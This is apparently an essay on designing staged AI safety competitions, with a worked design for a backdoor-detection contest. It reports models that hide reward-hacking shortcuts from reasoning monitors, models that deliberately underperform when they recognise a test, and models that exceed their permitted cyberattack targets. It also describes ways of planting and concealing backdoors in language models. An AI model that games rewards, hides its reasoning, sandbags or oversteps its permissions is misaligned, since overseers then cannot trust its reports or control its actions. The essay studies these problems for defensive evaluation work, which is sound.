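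According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

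A contest that scored models on how often they talked about cheating would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Both runs were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

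Scoring the solutions instead of the reasoning would have caught the problem here, because Google could recognise signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves. But entrants may also learn to avoid the signs that the organiser looks for. The organiser can at least keep a second measure that entrants never see and check whether the two measures rise and fall together.

Written reasoning may also be more reliable evidence for some models than for others. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. The benchmark that measures this control did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew about it, and an organiser who relied on reading the model's reasoning would have had no warning.

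### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas robots play the same way in an official match as in any other. One entry in OpenAI's gpt-oss contest included cases where a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Companies now routinely look for this, and Google's assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks has a section on it.

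Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information it should have reported. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that somebody might be testing it. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

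A competition repeats a well-known format and publishes examples of it, which may help models recognise when they are being tested. A held-out test set gives little protection, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen the question. Relaxations might help, since removing an artificial condition also removes a clue. A model has less reason to suspect a test in a realistic office task with ordinary mistakes and irrelevant emails than in a tidy one where a file named "secrets" sits next to the instructions. Organisers still can't be sure they have removed every clue.

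The objection is weaker if entrants supply tools for making models safer rather than the models themselves. A program that examines a model's weights for a backdoor doesn't depend on how that model behaves under observation. Likewise, in a control evaluation the red team can instruct a model to attack, so the result is still valid even if the model would otherwise behave well because it suspects a test.

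### More capable or safer?

A rising safety score can also be a side effect of general progress. A larger model knows more facts, so it may give fewer false answers without being more willing to admit what it doesn't know. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues summarised each model's general ability in a single number, based on ordinary benchmarks, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. Developers could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

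However, not every measure of safety rises with ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the company's most aligned. One of OpenAI's tests measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task tries to go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else.

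Both results concern a model exceeding its permission, but they point in opposite directions. OpenAI designed its test after a real incident at the AI company Hugging Face and may have fixed that kind of failure without fixing others. Differences between the two tests could also explain the disagreement. Either way, an organiser who used only one test would have drawn a misleading conclusion about whether OpenAI's models were getting safer.

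Contests are well suited to countering safetywashing because the organiser can make everyone use the same model, as Concordia's organisers did with Gemma 2. The drawback is that a fixed model becomes dated, as RoboCup's NAO robots did. A method that works on a small model from two years ago may not work on a current one, and some problems, such as skilful deception, may hardly arise in a model too weak for them.

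### Tests that last only months

RoboCup's Standard Platform League kept its orange ball until 2016, 18 years after the league began, but AI benchmarks become too easy much faster. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to 李 (2026) in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. Later that month the model solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. In a yearly contest, entrants might have failed almost completely in one edition and got nearly everything right in the next.

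AISI's simulated networks did not go unbeaten for much longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) dates the first success on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, to April 2026. AISI reported that a newer version of the same model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building that network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last "a lot longer", but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

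AISI has had the same difficulty with its forecasts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that pace too. Over a year, the first rate multiplies capabilities by about 2.8 and the second by nearly six. An organiser who used the first estimate to plan a task a year ahead would have made it much too easy.

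Organizers can run rounds more often than once a year, as TrojAI did, but this doesn't help if each new test takes five months to build and fails on its first use.

The organiser can also keep further steps in reserve. Zero Energy still had many simplifications. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several of them, including:

- no human or AI defenders who could respond to an attack
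- one of Windows' built-in protections switched off, because it did not work well in the simulation
- no real users, cloud services or leftover old systems
- an error in the network's setup that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

AISI also turned off the models' safeguards for the tests. An organiser could remove most of these simplifications one at a time, much as RoboCup removed its beacons. Adding active defenders would probably be the most useful change, because the defenders could improve along with the attackers.

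A test can also include several levels of difficulty from the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which asks models to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none solved | none solved |

Stronger models could still do better at the top level. The three lower levels are less well ordered, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all of them and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. A task that people consider slightly harder may be no harder for an AI system, so organisers should try tasks on real entrants before ordering them.

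Epoch AI followed FrontierMath with a benchmark of 68 significant problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still unsolved as of August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). AI systems have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and a computer can check the proofs. Using unsolved problems avoids leaked answers and provides a natural supply of hard questions. Few safety problems have solutions that a computer can check this way.

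Whether a test is saturated can also depend on its conditions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organiser's standard harness, the software through which a model plays the games and keeps notes. The test is saturated if we use OpenAI's figure, but the model still has plenty of room to improve with the standard harness. An organiser who fixes the harness in advance can at least compare entrants fairly.

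The objection about speed mostly concerns tests of ability, and safety methods often score far below the maximum. In the last TrojAI round on language models, even the best backdoor detector did little better than guessing. Contestants in public competitions have made almost every AI agent they attacked break its rules. In a contest on such problems, the test models are likely to become obsolete before scores approach the maximum.

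### More entries than anyone can read

AI can also help entrants produce far more entries. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions and lists 1,665 for 2027. Its committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to review even if only one member reviewed each paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports even faster growth at ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 12,000 papers for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

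The committee was worried about the quality of submissions as well as their number. AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them or why they matter, and such authors could not answer questions at the conference. For 2027, authors must put their names on their submissions, make them public and submit no more than five. They must also record a talk of about 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to present it, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

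These rules did not prevent a large increase in submissions. The total exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had expected, though it might have been much higher without the limits, as the committee had thought possible. The committee calls the limits experiments.

How much this matters to a safety contest depends on how entries are scored. NIST's computers could score another thousand backdoor detectors if somebody paid for the computing time, although the extra scores would reveal more about the test set. Human judging is more vulnerable. BASALT's published judgements took 273 hours for 17 players, so comparing 170 players as thoroughly would take about 2,700 hours. Requiring entrants to give their names and limiting entries per person would help in both cases by making it harder for one entrant to use many accounts.

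The compulsory talk is harder to justify in a contest than at STOC. STOC is meant to help people learn from each other's work, so it makes sense to reject authors who can't explain theirs. A backdoor detector that reliably works is valuable even if its developer can't explain it. But nobody can test a detector on every possible backdoor, and an explanation of why it works may be the best evidence that it will work on backdoors it hasn't been tested on.

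### Sorting the problems

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the decision a safety test should inform. The organiser then works out which threats matter and which abilities would make them possible, and sets the level at which each ability counts as dangerous. That level should be reasonably easy to measure and closely connected to the threat. Experts should also be able to agree on whether a model has reached it, so the organiser should settle any disputes about the level while designing the test.

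A simplification can remove the point of a test. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a model can discover unknown security flaws. The model may instead recall a flaw from its training data or look it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but real attackers have that access, so the test no longer represents the threat well. By contrast, removing RoboCup's beacons brought the task closer to real soccer without changing what the robots were trying to do.

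The table sorts some safety problems by whether organisers can score them, whether an easier version keeps the point, and whether they can make the task harder by degrees:

| Problem | Can be scored? | Easier version keeps the point? | Can get harder by degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting agents from hijacking | yes | mostly | yes |
| Containing a model that may be hostile | yes, given a good red team | mostly | yes |
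| Refusing dangerous requests | partly | mostly | yes |
| Finding planted backdoors | yes | partly | yes |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | yes | partly | yes, but steps wear out fast |
| Learning goals that are hard to specify | only by human judgement | partly | yes, until judges can't keep up |
| Cooperation between agents | partly | doubtful | yes |
| Finding aims that nobody planted | no | doubtful | unclear |

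Protecting agents from hijacking is probably the best candidate. An organiser can check whether an agent followed an attacker's instructions and whether it still did its job, so an agent can't win by refusing to do anything. The first round might use known attacks on a simple email task, and later rounds could add new attackers, longer tasks and less predictable documents. Containing a possibly hostile model has similar advantages, but Transformer described such tests as rudimentary and not standardised. If that is still partly true, a contest might help standardise them.

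Refusing dangerous requests is harder to score because somebody has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. In biology or chemistry, the judge has to be an expert, and the organiser may have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous questions. Planted backdoors are easier to score, and competitions have already run rounds on them for years. However, the organiser has to keep changing how it plants them, or entrants will learn its habits.

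Dangerous abilities are quite easy to test in stages but a poor subject for a prize. A contest that paid for the highest score on Zero Energy would reward people for building AI systems that are better at hacking. The AI Cyber Challenge avoided some of this problem by also scoring repairs. Without a defensive task like this, tests of dangerous abilities seem better suited to an institute such as AISI than to an open competition.

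When a goal is hard to specify, human judges can compare results, as they did in BASALT. Those judges could tell a good Minecraft waterfall from a bad one, but they would have more trouble telling a sound business plan from one that only looked sound. Judging would eventually become unreliable as tasks got harder. Cooperation is easier to score because organisers can add up every agent's rewards, but it is harder to define. Melting Pot used this kind of scoring, and its winning team exploited unfamiliar agents.

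Detecting aims that nobody planted is the problem least suited to a staged competition, even though it may matter most. An organiser could start with crudely planted aims and make them subtler each year, but in the last stage, with a model whose aims nobody knows, there would be no known answer to score entries against. A detector that had done well on every planted aim might deserve some trust at that point, but how much would depend on whether natural aims resemble planted ones, which the competition could not test.

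## How could a staged safety competition be built?

Suppose an organiser wants to run a contest in finding hidden behaviours in language models. This is a useful example because TrojAI's rounds exposed several ways such a contest can go wrong. The design is illustrative and nobody has run it. Its sizes, time limits and pass marks are invented, but most of its rules come from real contests.

### Advice from earlier organisers

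Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to choose one main question and measure it with one simple score. An organiser with two questions should run two tracks instead of combining both in one formula. They recommend a development phase, in which entrants submit often and see their scores, followed by a final in which each team submits one entry, scored on fresh data. Before launch, volunteers should look for flaws, ideally in a small trial run, and those volunteers should not be allowed to compete.

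They also suggest picking test material that separates good methods from bad ones. For example, a set of models is useful if the best known method scores 90% on it and a crude one scores 55%, but not if all methods score between 55% and 60%, however realistic the set may be.

The organiser of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE changed the contest between stages. The contest ran from 2018 to 2022 and offered $10 million for robots that let a person see, act and feel present somewhere else. Judges operated the robots after no more than an hour of training. In the semifinals, the judges used them to do a puzzle, hold a business meeting and visit a mock museum. The finals took place on a 40-metre course made to look like another planet. The robots now had to run without cables and attempt ten tasks in a fixed order, and one failure ended the run.

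Scores in the semifinals had partly saturated. According to Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, judges were satisfied that they could understand the operator in 96% of entries. XPRIZE therefore cut the share of points that depended on judges' impressions from 66% to 33%. In the finals, Pollen Robotics rose from 12th place to second, and iCub fell from second to 14th. Network trouble contributed to these changes and was worst for teams such as iCub that had not had to use the organiser's network in the semifinals.

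The new course hardly tested social interaction, which had been much of the original point. Teams also had the tasks and sample objects five months ahead. That was tight for teams that had to ship a robot abroad, but long enough for several to build equipment just for the drill or the rough-surfaced rock. Hauser and colleagues suggest withholding details until a few days before the event, or announcing many more tasks than the final will use. They also suggest adding up points across tasks, as in a decathlon. Organisers, judges and competitors wrote the paper, so these are largely criticisms of their own event.

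### What entrants would have to do

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street held a contest similar to the one imagined here. It planted backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter language models and in a small warm-up model. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger and three solved the first large model, but nobody solved the other two. The results on those two models therefore couldn't be used to tell which entrants had better methods.

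Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, announced triggers for all three large models and later reported that all three were wrong. The method included using the published interests of the models' creators as clues. The main evidence was that a model given the supposed trigger agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, but the underlying model was only going along with the prompt. Another entrant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, found a trigger for the second model that seemed promising until it also worked on the first. The organiser described the warm-up backdoor as needing the first 15 digits of pi, but it often fired when someone merely mentioned pi.

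The illustrative contest would have two tracks. In the detection track, a program receives a test model and reports whether somebody planted a hidden behaviour in it. Half of the test models are clean, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. In the demonstration track, the program also has to describe the behaviour and supply prompts that trigger it. The organiser runs those prompts on the test model and on a clean copy. A demonstration counts only if the behaviour appears at least 20 percentage points more often in the test model. This check would have rejected most of the false alarms at Jane Street.

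To make research into the organiser's hobbies useless, several people would write a long list of behaviours and draw from it by lot.

### Four stages

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | 1 billion parameters, one family | up to 14 billion, three families | up to 70 billion | supplied by outside developers |
| Hidden behaviour | a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase | 20 behaviours, planted in four ways | new behaviours, planted by paid rivals | known only to the developer, or to nobody |
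| Help for entrants | original model, 200 labelled examples | 100 labelled examples | 20 labelled examples | none |
| Common code | simple baseline detector | the same, plus an investigator agent | best published detectors, combined | as in stage 3 |
| Limit per test model | 10 minutes, one GPU | 30 minutes, one GPU | one hour, four GPUs | as in stage 3 |
| Models in the final | 800 | 800 | 200 | 60 sealed, 10 ordinary |
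| Next stage opens when | three teams reach 85% | three teams reach 85%, and 75% on a check set | three teams reach 80% | – |

Stage 1 is deliberately easy. Entrants know what kind of flaw to look for and can compare each test model with the original it came from. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) set a precedent with their SaTML contest, in which every language model had the same kind of backdoor.

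In stage 2 the organiser withholds the original model and varies both the behaviours and the method of planting them. A contest that used only one method could easily pick a detector that fails on all the others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator with various tools found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest of the four resulting groups and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved much on plain conversation with the model.

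Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training code and investigator, so the organiser could give every entrant the same investigator code. All entrants would use the same language model to run it, as in Concordia. The published AuditBench models would be fine for practice but useless for the final, since anyone can study them.

In stage 3, paid teams take over planting the flaws from the organiser. They plant flaws that they expect current detectors to miss, as entrants did in one track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, and the organiser checks that each flaw works. These teams can't enter detectors in the same edition.

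In stage 4, six outside developers each supply ten models. They randomly choose which ones get a planted flaw and keep the answers sealed until entries close. Another ten models are ordinary releases in which nobody is known to have planted anything. These have no answer key, so they appear only in the demonstration track, where a panel judges the reports, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss contest. The panel has no clean copy for comparison, so it checks whether the reported behaviour is repeatable and whether it contradicts what the developer says about the model.

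A stage can't end until three teams have reached the mark, because a single high score might come from a loophole. If the best score stays below 60% for two editions, the organiser adds an easier intermediate step.

The organiser should have stage 2 ready before stage 1 opens. Two months after AuditBench appeared, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported a tool that raised the investigator's success on the document-trained models from about 43% to between 83% and 91%. Those models were the easier half of the benchmark, but a contest built on it would have been close to its pass mark almost at once.

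### How many test models?

If a detector's true accuracy is p, its score on n test models has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a detector that is 80% accurate, testing on 200 models gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% range is roughly twice that, ±5.5 points, so the detector could plausibly score anything from 74% to 86%. Halving that range takes four times as many models, so 800 models would narrow it to ±2.8 points.

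Two teams can be compared a little more precisely than these ranges suggest, because both face the same models and only the models on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose one team scores 84% and another 80%, and they disagree on a fifth of the models. With 200 models, the first team is right on 24 of the 40 disagreements, and equally good teams would differ by at least that much about one time in four. With 800 models, it is right on 96 of 160, and equally good teams would differ by at least that much about one time in 70. If luck could reasonably explain the difference, the teams should share the prize.

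Having many entrants also makes it more likely that someone will score well by luck. If 100 entrants guess at random on 200 models, the average score is 50%, but the best is expected to be about 59%. If each of them guesses once a week for 12 weeks, the best of the 1,200 attempts is expected to be about 62%. Entrants therefore need to score 65% on 200 practice models to reach the final. On the final's 800 models, the best of 100 guessers would get only about 54%.

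Escalante and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the number of models in a test: divide 100 by the winner's expected error rate. An error rate of 20% gives 500 models, and 10% gives 1,000. By this rule, 800 models are enough until the winner's error rate falls below 12.5%, when the stage would be about to close anyway.

Having half of the models flawed is unrealistic, but a smaller share would make the scores less precise. If only 80 of the 800 were flawed, a detector that always answered "clean" would score 90%, so the organiser would have to average the accuracy on flawed and clean models. For a detector that is 80% accurate on both, that average has a margin of error of ±4.6 points, about the same as with 288 evenly divided models. It seems better to keep the even split for ranking and publish the false alarm rate separately, so that users can work out how likely an alarm is to be correct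 where flaws are rare.

Model size is the other constraint. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that Jane Street's organisers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU hours on their three large models. At that rate, 200 such models would take 1.3 million GPU hours. Stage 3 is therefore limited to 200 models of at most 70 billion parameters, even though this widens the range to ±5.5 again. The 60 sealed models in stage 4 give a range of about ±10, which is narrow enough to tell a good detector from guessing but too wide to rank the good detectors.

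### Making fresh test models

The organiser trains the models for the final, or in the later stages receives them, only after entries close. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes the same order for the Konwinski Prize.

Every flawed model then needs a check, because planting a flaw sometimes fails. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and more often than the unmodified model by clearly more than 20 points. Only seven of the 13 AuditBench models it screened passed. If the organiser's own models passed at the same rate, it would have to train about 740 to get the 400 flawed ones it needs. Models that fail would go into a separate, unranked test, since TrojAI's partners found its rejected models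 useful for trying detectors on weaker backdoors.

The clean models need extra training too. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training may leave traces that reveal a planted behaviour. If the flawed models alone were trained this way, a detector could look for signs of recent training and ignore behaviour. Each clean model therefore gets the same amount of training as a flawed one, by the same method, but on something harmless, such as a preference for short paragraphs.

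### Rules for entries and code

Escalante and colleagues warn that too many entry requirements discourage people from taking part, and TrojAI's requirement to submit packaged software may have had this effect. During the development phase, entrants would therefore upload only their answers for the 200 practice models, once a week. They would register under their own names, as researchers submitting to STOC must.

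Teams that reach 65% submit a program for the final, and the organiser runs it without a network connection, as NIST did. Any number of teams can qualify, as with LAGR's pass mark. If the program crashes on one model, it gets no score for that model and moves on to the next, unlike the robots in the XPRIZE final.

The time limits keep the contest affordable. In stage 1, running 100 programs for ten minutes on each of 800 models would take about 13,300 GPU hours. If only 30 teams pass a trial round first, stage 1 would take 4,000. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens add that filtering entrants this way makes it less likely that the winner was just lucky. Running everything on the organiser's machines also helps entrants who don't have their own. One entrant in Jane Street's contest complained in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that no average user could run models as large as the ones in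 that contest.

In stages 1 and 2, each team would also hand over the program that trains its detector, so that the organiser could retrain the detector on examples from a model family the team has never seen. *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions* (Sun, Falco and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test for robot assembly, in which teams received changed design files at the start of the event. Those teams could adapt their robots by hand, but here the program would have to adapt by itself. Escalante and colleagues note that training on the organiser's machines has become impractical for very large models, so this rule would not apply in stage 3.

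Finalists publish their code within 30 days of the results or sit out the next edition, a rule modelled on the Standard Platform League's deadline. The organiser must be able to rerun prizewinners' code, a condition that MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* set for its backdoor contest. Later entrants may reuse everything if they add one substantial part of their own, a looser condition than the one in B-Human's first licence. Reuse can bring quick results. ARC Prize describes one of its 2026 milestone winners as the "spiritual successor" of the entry that won its preview contest. People could misuse the methods for planting flaws in stage 3, so only vetted researchers would get those, much as with the attacks from Gray Swan's later contest.

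### Comparing editions and changing the task

The competition would run twice a year, and each edition would include two kinds of anchor. First, the organiser runs the baseline and the three best earlier detectors on the new test models, as DARPA did with LAGR's baseline code. If it has a detector's training program, it retrains that detector on the new examples before the test. This avoids the problem of a robot that gets lost only because the goals have changed colour. Second, every finalist runs on 200 models from stage 1 that never leave the organiser's machines. These 200 don't count towards the ranking because, as Sun and colleagues observe, a fixed task encourages over-engineering.

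After stage 1 closes, a team must still score at least 75% on its questions to win a later stage. This rule is meant to prevent what happened at XPRIZE, which dropped the questions that nearly everyone could pass and ended up with a different contest. A retired stage stays online as practice for newcomers, without prizes.

The organiser publishes the full list of planned changes at the start, like the Middle Size League's roadmap, but without dates, because results decide when each stage opens. Teams then get 90 days with the new example models before the final. The SaTML conference allowed about as long for its 2026 contest on removing backdoors. Each model in that contest had been poisoned using a different undisclosed method, according to IEEE SaTML's *Call for Participation*. A two-week trial round comes first, after which the organiser freezes the scoring to avoid changing it too late,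 as the AI Driving Olympics did. The organiser publishes three times as many behaviours as the final needs, following the advice of Hauser and colleagues.

### Two ways it could fail

Entrants might learn little beyond how the organiser plants flaws, as happened with several TrojAI detectors. To check for this, a second team makes a check set of 200 models using a method that the organiser does not use. If a detector scores 80% on the main set, a gap of up to about six points between its scores on the two sets could be chance. A larger gap might only mean that the check set is harder, so the trend between editions is a more reliable sign. If the best scores rise on the main set but stay flat on the check set, entrants are learning the organiser's methods. The organiser should then change those methods before moving to the next stage, whatever the main scores are.

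The contest could also produce detectors that find every planted flaw but don help with behaviour nobody intended. Stage 4 roughly tests this. The organiser gives the original baseline investigator the same ten ordinary models and the same computing time as the leading entries, and the judges assess all the reports without knowing where they came from. If, for example, they confirm 12 of 50 reports from the leading entries and 11 of 50 from the baseline, the first three stages will have taught entrants little beyond how to find planted flaws. If they confirm few reports from either source, the result will be harder to interpret, because the ten models might contain little to find.
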